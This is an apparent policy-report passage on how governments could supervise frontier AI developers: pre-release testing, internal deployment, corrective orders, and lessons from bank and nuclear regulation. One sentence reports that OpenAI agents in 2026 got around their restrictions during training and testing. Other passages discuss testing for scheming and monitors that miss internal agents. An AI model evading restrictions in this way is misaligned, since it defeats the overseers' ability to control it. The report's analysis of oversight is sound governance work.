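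An earlier Warner bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of July 2026, shows how difficult mandatory review is to design. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests used to determine which models are covered.

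The bill would guarantee officials access to the model but very little else. If the NSA discovered on day 20 that a model could break into hospital networks, it could share guidance, but the developer could ignore it and release the model two days later. The bill doesn't say what happens if testing runs late, or how a company could dispute a result. A developer that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 a day after notice and seven days to comply. A year of fines at that minimum would total about $36.5 million, which a leading developer could treat as a business expense. Handing over the weights would also create a second copy, which on-site testing avoids.

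### Making a test count

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Setting aside the time will not help much if the company keeps changing the model during the test. It should freeze a release candidate before testers arrive and decide in advance which later changes require another test. Further training or a weaker classifier would require one, unlike a new colour scheme for the app.

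Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and the version meant for customers to measure how well the safeguards hold. They also need enough computing power to run tasks repeatedly, because a model that fails a hacking task once may succeed on the twentieth try.

The company then needs time to respond. If it allows 30 days for testing, 14 for fixes and 7 for a second test, review takes 51 days, almost half the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give as the interval between major releases. Engineers can work on the next model during the review, so the company does not have to release fewer models a year. But each model would arrive about seven weeks later, which hurts the company most if competitors skip the test.

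The release form should list every serious finding from government testers and the company's written answer to each. The executive who signs the form can accept a risk but has to give a reason, and the safety committee should see both the decision and the reason. Everyone who signs also needs clearance to read classified findings. If only a junior security officer has that clearance, the chief executive will be approving the release based on a summary.

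The company should not announce a release date until it has the test results. Once customers have a date, the company has a commercial reason to refuse a tester who asks for another week.

### Internal use

None of this affects a model that stays inside the company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their strongest models internally first, because automating AI research would help the leader pull further ahead. A company might never release some of these models, in which case a test required before release would never take place.

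They recommend that developers test models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend) before internal use, and limit who may use the models and for what. One body would oversee these decisions, and a separate team would monitor use day to day. They also recommend that companies share information about a model's abilities and safeguards with relevant government agencies before deploying it internally. In September 2026, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before internal and external deployment.

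Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and EU, and found that in most of them "deployment" could be read to include internal use. The EU AI Act's preamble is ambiguous. One sentence exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but under the next, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require may arrive long after internal use begins.

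A legislature could require the government to test a model before its developer uses it internally, but this would be hard to administer. Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, and staff must use a model to find out what is wrong with it. Officials would be overwhelmed or would approve most versions with little review.

It would be better to base the review on what the model is allowed to do. Researchers could question a new model in a closed environment without asking permission. The company would need an outside review before letting agents reach the internet unsupervised or change the code that trains the next model. This would not have fully protected against the OpenAI agents of 2026, which got around their restrictions during training and testing, before anyone had decided to give them wider access. Supervisors would still need regular information about what happens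 in training and testing environments.

### Who can order a correction

A corrective order is an instruction to change, delay or stop a practice or a model. Only the EU has given officials broad power to issue such orders for frontier models.

| Regime | What officials can order | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 gives no express power to change or delay a model | The attorney general can sue only over the law's existing duties |
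| New York | The new office can add reporting duties by rule, but has no express power to change or delay a model | As in California |
| EU | Steps to comply, measures to reduce a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Federal framework and accord | Nothing | No penalty, though the government has other ways to press a company |
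| CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Nothing | No penalty |

Illinois followed California's approach. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to "request" measures, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that intentionally or negligently ignore a request. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

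The AI Office can begin by discussing the problem with the company in a structured dialogue. If the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This suits a technical dispute, because the company usually knows better than officials which fix will work. A market restriction would be less useful against a model that the company uses only internally and does not sell.

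### The ladder from advice to an order

American bank supervisors have more steps between a conversation and a penalty:

1. An examiner gives informal advice, for example by telling a manager that a control looks weak.
2. Examiners put the criticism in a written finding. The Federal Reserve calls it a "matter requiring attention", or "requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent, and expects a correction by a set date.
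3. The bank signs an informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding. It is usually confidential, and a court will not enforce it.
4. The agency issues a formal order, often with the bank's consent. It is normally public, and violations can bring fines.
5. In the worst cases, regulators can remove executives, restrict the business or take away the bank's charter or deposit insurance.

Each step gives the bank a reason to act before the next one. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on responsive regulation theory to argue that a warning has little force if its recipient knows that no order will follow. California's office is in roughly this position. Its staff can express concern, but SB 53 provides no order between that and a lawsuit by the attorney general.

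A written finding is effective only if someone tracks it until the problem is fixed. Suppose the AI Office tells a developer on 1 June that its safeguards against biological misuse fail when users write in Hungarian, and asks for a fix within 30 days. The company should log the finding verbatim, along with the affected models, the executive responsible, the deadline, and the evidence that would prove the problem solved. Until the problem is solved, the company might block the topic in Hungarian altogether.

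By 20 June the engineers have a new classifier. The executive cannot close the finding on their word alone, so the risk team attacks the safeguard in Hungarian and several other languages, in case the engineers have fixed only the original example. The safeguard still fails in Finnish. The finding stays open in the log, and the company tells the AI Office before the deadline that it needs ten more days. After a successful second test, internal audit checks the evidence and the company asks the official to agree that the matter is closed. The company then adds the same test to the list for the next model, because a new model can easily reintroduce an old weakness.

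A common mistake is to close a finding once there is a plan to fix it, or to keep extending the deadline until nobody remembers the original one. The log should therefore keep every deadline, and the safety committee should see any finding that has missed two of them.

### "Who Can Say No?"

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a smaller first step that developers could take without a new law. In *Who Can Say No?*, they ask every developer to answer three questions in public:

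- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has neither used nor tested this power may say so. Much of what developers now publish would not meet this standard, because it describes a committee without showing that the committee can stop anything.

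The paper then calls for three kinds of record. A governance map names who holds each power to stop, who can override them, and who must be told of the override. A decision register records each consequential decision and lists every AI agent with its owner, purpose, permissions and expiry date. The third record shows how long the company took to build each new generation of model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance.

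The map would help a supervisor most at the start, because officials would know whom to call and could compare the map with what happened in a real dispute. It takes almost no effort to produce. The register would be more useful over time, since an official could pick ten decisions at random and ask to see the evidence for each. Its weakness is that the word "consequential" could let a company leave out the decision to treat odd network traffic as minor, which was the kind of decision that mattered at OpenAI.

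The two numbers are harder to interpret. Suppose one model took 120 days to build and 40 to check, and its successor took 80 and 70. Checking may be falling behind, or the second team may have been more thorough. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the numbers do not measure safety and that companies will try to manipulate them. The researchers put more weight on "review debt", the unresolved questions a company carries into its next model, and want each company to state in advance what it must finish before going further. A supervisor would learn more from the list of unresolved questions than from either number.

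Publishing all this would not let outsiders stop anything. The paper leaves that power to a later contract, under which a supervisor paid from a pooled fund could halt certain actions, such as a very large training run or the use of agents outside a closed environment. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper's fifty historical examples are analogies rather than tests. But trying the map and the register at one developer would be inexpensive and would soon show whether officials used them.

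### Discretion, reasons and appeal

An official with power to stop a model may use it badly. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reports that in August Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained of "unpredictable" oversight and opaque standards after the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework the administration was using disclaims any power to license, so a government can evidently be arbitrary even without formal powers.

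Formal powers can come with protections for the companies subject to them. Under the AI Act, the Commission must give its reasons for a measure and normally allow the provider at least ten working days to respond, although it can act sooner in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. American bank regulators can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend it.

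Officials who must give written reasons are more disciplined because they have to identify the evidence and the rule they are applying. If the agency publishes a version without dangerous details, the next company can also see how officials think. An appeal is less reliable protection in this industry. If a court takes a year to overturn a mistaken order, the company's model may be obsolete by the time it wins, and judges may have trouble weighing classified test results.

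An AI supervisor's emergency orders should therefore expire quickly, perhaps after 14 days, unless a separate panel with technical members agrees to extend them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar short emergency stop that only an independent body can prolong. Fourteen days may be too short to understand a strange failure, and officials may let a dangerous model go because they have run out of time. A company that loses a month to a mistaken order will complain loudly, but few people will hear about an order that officials should have given and did not. The paper so proposes that supervisors record their decisions not to act, and that someone review those too.

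## What banking and nuclear power show

Officials have worked inside banks and nuclear plants for decades, so researchers can use those industries to check some of the claims made for supervising AI developers. Economists have good evidence that closely supervised banks take less risk. They have weaker evidence that strong internal governance lowers risk, and hardly any studies examine both whether an official's criticism changes how a firm is run and whether that change reduces losses.

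### Banks that get more attention

Officials spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so comparing heavily supervised banks with lightly supervised ones is misleading. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing similar banks whose supervision differs because of where they are located. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies through twelve regional banks, whose boundaries date from 1913, and each concentrates on the largest firms in its own district. A medium-sized bank might be the fourth largest in one district, while a very similar bank ranks eleventh in another.

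Time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed that examiners spent at least twice as many hours on the top-ranked banks as the banks' size, complexity and riskiness would predict. The researchers then matched each top-ranked bank with two similar, lower-ranked banks in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. This gave them 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks.

The top-ranked banks, which were supervised more closely, had a share of bad loans roughly 15% to 25% lower and earnings about 40% less volatile. The researchers estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with a 9% to 10% fall in volatility, which protects a bank from default about as well as extra capital worth 1.5% to 2% of its assets. The difference was largest in downturns. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable, and they did not grow significantly more slowly.

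The method excludes the very largest banks because they have no lower-ranked equivalents, so the largest top-ranked bank in the matched sample had just under $100 billion in assets. Several of the differences are only marginally statistically significant, and Hirtle and colleagues could not tell which of the supervisors' actions caused them. They suggest that supervision gives risk managers more influence inside a bank, but they did not test this. Bisetti (2023) uses agency theory to propose a related idea, that officials who monitor a bank's managers save its shareholders some of the cost of monitoring them.

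### When the supervisors left

A badly planned office move in 1983 provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. Savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, answered to regional Federal Home Loan Banks. The regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach, and offered its staff poor relocation packages. In its supervision division, 37 of 48 employees quit. That left two field supervisors to watch almost 500 associations across 550,000 square miles, and supervision took about two years to return to normal.

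Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered associations with those in the rest of the country, which had the same rules but kept their supervisors. By the end of 1985, the district's associations had put about 7 percentage points more of their assets into risky property lending and related investments. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their official filings made them look safer because their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but the ratios rose only because the associations used accounting devices to inflate them. Without those devices, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to the other associations.

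The result holds when Texas, which had an oil boom and some notoriously reckless lenders, is excluded. It also holds in a comparison of Arkansas and Missouri, two states where oil mattered equally little. Commercial banks in the same district had different supervisors and showed no such change. In early 1986 the other districts promised 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the build-up of risky assets stopped. By a rough calculation, the lapse in supervision caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion.

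The rules stayed the same, so the damage came from having almost nobody to apply them. A state that passes an AI law and gives its new office three employees could have the same problem. But nearly all supervision disappeared at once in this episode, so it is weak evidence of how much one more examiner would help an office that already has nineteen.

Federal Reserve employees wrote both studies, and the Fed has an interest in finding that supervision works. That matters less for the findings on savings associations, because a different agency, which Congress abolished in 1989, supervised them. Other research mostly supports the two studies' findings. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, cites work by Delis and others that found less risk at banks after public enforcement actions such as cease-and-desist orders.

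### Risk officers with and without power

Neither study measures what happened inside the firms. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tries to measure how much authority risk managers had at 72 listed American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. Four parts of its index cover whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the bank's five highest-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance and whether the committee meets more often than average.

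"Tail risk" here means a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose pre-crisis index was one standard deviation higher (well above average, but not exceptional) had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. It also had fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index went with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method.

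Cautious banks may both avoid risk and appoint strong risk officers, in which case the officers deserve less credit for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

Banks may appoint risk officers merely to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with traders. In 1994, 40% of the banks studied had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, yet the financial system nearly collapsed that year. Having the position no longer distinguished one bank from another, but the officer's rank and pay still did. In 2009 the officer was among the five highest-paid people at only 43.5% of the banks. A supervisor of AI developers should therefore ask how the risk officer's pay compares with the head of research's, and when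 the officer last prevailed in a dispute.

Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did in the following years. Losing money was apparently not enough to make them change. That is a reason to want outside pressure, but the study behind this finding did not test whether supervisors provided any.

### Examiners at banks and inspectors at reactors

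*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the New York Fed's supervision of the large firms in its district, which included 12 of the 16 that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. In 2014 each firm had its own supervisory team of 8 to 21 people, averaging 12. A typical firm also had about nine specialists in subjects such as credit or liquidity, which brought the average to roughly 20.

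A senior officer leads each team and deals with the firm's chief executive and board. Financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, other members follow the main lines of business, and risk specialists talk to internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. The team reads reports that the firm wrote for its own managers and directors to learn what the decision-makers knew. Members often ask several people the same question, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

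In 2014 the teams spent about 60% of their time on regular monitoring and other routine work, and the rest on deeper investigations of one subject, sometimes across several firms. They had too many reports to study them all in detail, so they looked mainly for changes. A supervisor of AI developers could work in much the same way. After a release, for example, it could ask the lead researcher, the risk officer and the product manager separately why they thought the model's hacking tests were good enough.

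Nuclear inspectors can also examine the machinery in person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two resident inspectors at every operating American plant, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). They have offices on the site and can go almost anywhere without warning. On an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the overnight logs, attend the plant's planning meeting, review workers' reports of new faults and watch a test or repair. Specialists from regional offices join them for larger inspections.

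Two inspectors can cover a nuclear plant because its equipment stays in one place and changes slowly. Nobody has measured their effect as well as economists have measured that of bank examiners, partly because every plant has resident inspectors, which leaves no comparison group.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried about the bank.

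Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. In late 2021 they issued six findings about its readiness for large withdrawals. In May 2022 they criticised its board oversight, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they rated it as not well managed. In November they issued a finding on interest-rate risk. When the bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

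The directors did not make managers fix the problems in time. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. When its model showed more interest-rate risk than its limit allowed, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still owned the same bonds. Senior managers' bonuses depended on short-term profits and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk.

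The supervisors were slow too. In 2022 they began preparing a memorandum of understanding, one of the milder steps between advice and orders, but had not issued it when the bank collapsed. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, found that examiners had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and they were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

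Part of the trouble was that every finding gave the bank time to write a plan, and none limited what it could do in the meantime. Officials could have pressed it to hold more cash until it had corrected its models. A list of 31 findings also makes it harder to see the two or three that could destroy the bank. A supervisor who finds that an AI developer's monitors do not cover its internal agents should list that finding first and seek limits on what the agents can reach until the monitors cover them.

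### Wells Fargo

In 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined Wells Fargo $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that there might have been 3.5 million such accounts. Its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had known since 2010 about some 700 internal complaints of employees gaming the sales incentives. The OCC later admitted that it had not followed up on the complaints properly.

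In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The bank could still make loans, but it had to shrink other assets to make room. It also agreed to replace four directors that year. It had to write and carry out plans for a more effective board and better risk management, and submit to an outside review.

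The order scheduled that review for September 2018, but the cap lasted until June 2025. In March 2020, Democratic staff of a House committee reported that the board had let managers send regulators inadequate plans. The board's chair and another director resigned within days. Charles Scharf, an outsider who had become chief executive a few months earlier, replaced most of the senior managers. The bank said that by the time the cap ended, it had about 10,000 more people in risk and control jobs than in 2018 and was spending $2.5 billion more a year on that work.

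The cap cost the bank more every year, unlike a fine, which a bank pays once. JPMorgan Chase, a competitor, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion in the same period. Directors who had tolerated poor plans therefore had a growing reason to insist on good ones. Still, Wells Fargo is only one bank, and Scharf might have rebuilt its controls without the cap. The cap also did not fix everything quickly. In 2022 another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over a range of failings, including wrongly repossessed cars.

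### Capture and the revolving door

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. It can happen because officials who deal with the same company every day may come to see its problems as the company does, or may hope to work there. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why it had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. The staff he interviewed described deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up.

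The revolving door, in which staff move between regulators and firms, can do more direct harm. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner. A friend who still worked at the New York Fed gave him confidential documents about a bank Bansal had once supervised. Both men pleaded guilty. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office, and about $36 million to the Federal Reserve.

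Wills lists many remedies that bank and nuclear regulators have tried. The evidence for them is thin:

| Measure | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: the Federal Reserve normally moves senior supervisors to another firm within five years | Brings in people with no attachment to the firm | Eisenbach and colleagues put the average stay at 2.3 years but did not test its effect |
| Offices away from the firm | Reduces daily social contact | Time on site fell from about 90% to 55% by 2014. Hirtle and colleagues cite studies in which banks took more risk after nearby supervisory offices closed |
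| A one-year ban on senior examiners joining a bank they examined | Makes a future job offer less tempting | Would not have prevented a friend from passing on documents |
| Examining one subject at several firms | Makes lenient treatment of one firm stand out | No separate measurement of its effect on capture |
| Several agencies | Gives a firm more than one supervisor to win over | Mixed: banks that changed supervisor typically got a better rating, and some put off corrections until a stricter supervisor arrived |

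The staff whom other districts sent to Dallas in 1986 provide some indirect support for rotation. They had no personal knowledge of the associations they examined, yet risk-taking stopped when they arrived. But there were also many more of them, so their fresh perspective may have mattered less than their numbers.

Rotation also means losing knowledge of the firm. In June 2026, the NRC gave more weight to keeping that knowledge at nuclear fuel facilities, which are separate from power plants. NRC (2026) raised the maximum stay of resident inspectors there from seven years to ten and added guidance on staying objective.

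### Compliance on paper

A firm can satisfy its supervisors' written demands without becoming safer. The savings associations did this with their capital ratios, and Silicon Valley Bank did it with its interest-rate model. The most alarming example is Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC became worried about cracks in the tops of reactors like this one and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, replied that earlier inspections suggested the reactor was safe. The NRC let the plant run until February 2002.

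Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the inspections, and paid $28 million. The plant had resident inspectors throughout, and the NRC's inspector general found that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the delay.

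The usual remedy is to check the work itself as well as the documents. Bank examiners follow individual transactions through the system, and nuclear inspectors watch repairs. This eventually worked at Davis-Besse, where the hole was discovered during the physical inspection that the NRC had demanded. An AI supervisor can similarly pick a safeguard from the developer's framework and ask staff to attack it while officials watch. Officials should choose the safeguard on the day, because a company that knows the test in advance can prepare for that test alone.

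### The turn from process to financial risk

American bank regulators now believe supervisors pay too much attention to paperwork. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to reserve most formal criticisms for violations of law and for practices likely to cause material financial harm. The following month, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to put material financial risks ahead of processes, procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut about 30% of the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters by the end of 2026.

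Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, cites Silicon Valley Bank in support of this change. Examiners gave the bank a long list of findings, many about governance, while its exposure to rising interest rates went uncorrected. She also points out that many large banks had unsatisfactory supervisory ratings even though they had plenty of capital and cash. Barr, who remained on the Federal Reserve's board, objects that weak management often shows up before losses do, so examiners may act too late if they have to wait until financial harm is likely.

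The dates support Barr, because examiners criticised the bank's board and risk management ten months before the run, when there was still time to act. Bowman is right that they should have ranked their concerns, but supervisors can do that and still criticise governance. The complaint about process is not new. Eisenbach and colleagues describe a 2011 reorganisation at the New York Fed that was meant to make examiners look less at risk management and internal audit for their own sake, and more at how a bank made its money.

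In 2018 Congress exempted many large banks from some of the stricter rules it had imposed after the financial crisis. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, studied 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020. They found that the large banks that benefited became more profitable and spent less on compliance, but also took more risk. The law changed rules as well as supervision, so the study is only a partial guide to the effects of having fewer examiners.

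Nuclear supervision is moving in the same direction. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, combined with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), resident inspectors keep eight of their inspection procedures and lose five, and the most important parts of those five move elsewhere. The NRC argues that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of staff time and found very little.

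However, that record comes from plants under full inspection, so it cannot show how they will perform with less. In April the NRC also approved a plan to roughly halve the resources for security inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the plan phases out agency-led mock terrorist attacks, which tested each plant's guards every three years. Mock attacks are among the best protections against compliance that exists only on paper, because guards have to stop the attackers.

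### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bank supervisors can shift their focus from process to financial risk because they can measure that risk using capital, bad loans and share prices. Without an agreed measure of risk, AI supervisors could not easily do the same, and economists would struggle to test whether supervision helps. Even with good data on banks, Hirtle and Kovner find it difficult to separate the effect of public disclosures from that of changes in supervision and regulation, so banking offers only limited guidance on whether a disclosure law such as SB 53 will work on its own.

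The Wells Fargo cap also depended on a number that both sides could check. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be a limit on the computing power it uses for training. But a developer could comply and still make its models more dangerous by finding better methods. A ban on new releases would be easier to check, though it would not restrict internal use.

Frontier AI has few firms to supervise. Assigning 20 officials to each of the accord's six signatories would take only 120 people, fewer than a fifth of the staff in the New York Fed's supervision group in 2014. But having so few firms makes several of banking's remedies harder to use. Officials who rotated among six companies would soon have worked on all of them. A strict ban on officials later joining a developer could discourage good candidates, because few other employers need the same skills. If most of an AI office's staff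 quit, as happened in Little Rock, there would be no neighbouring offices like the eleven that sent replacements there. Researchers would also have too few companies to repeat the bank studies.

AI developers also change faster than banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed about 16 months after the first findings about its liquidity. An AI developer usually puts out a major release about every 110 days, so it would have released four new models in that time. It could have released about 24 while the cap on Wells Fargo was in force, and few of the problems officials had identified at the start would still have concerned a model in use. An AI supervisor therefore needs to impose temporary limits within days, such as keeping a developer's agents off the internet, and can negotiate lasting repairs afterwards.
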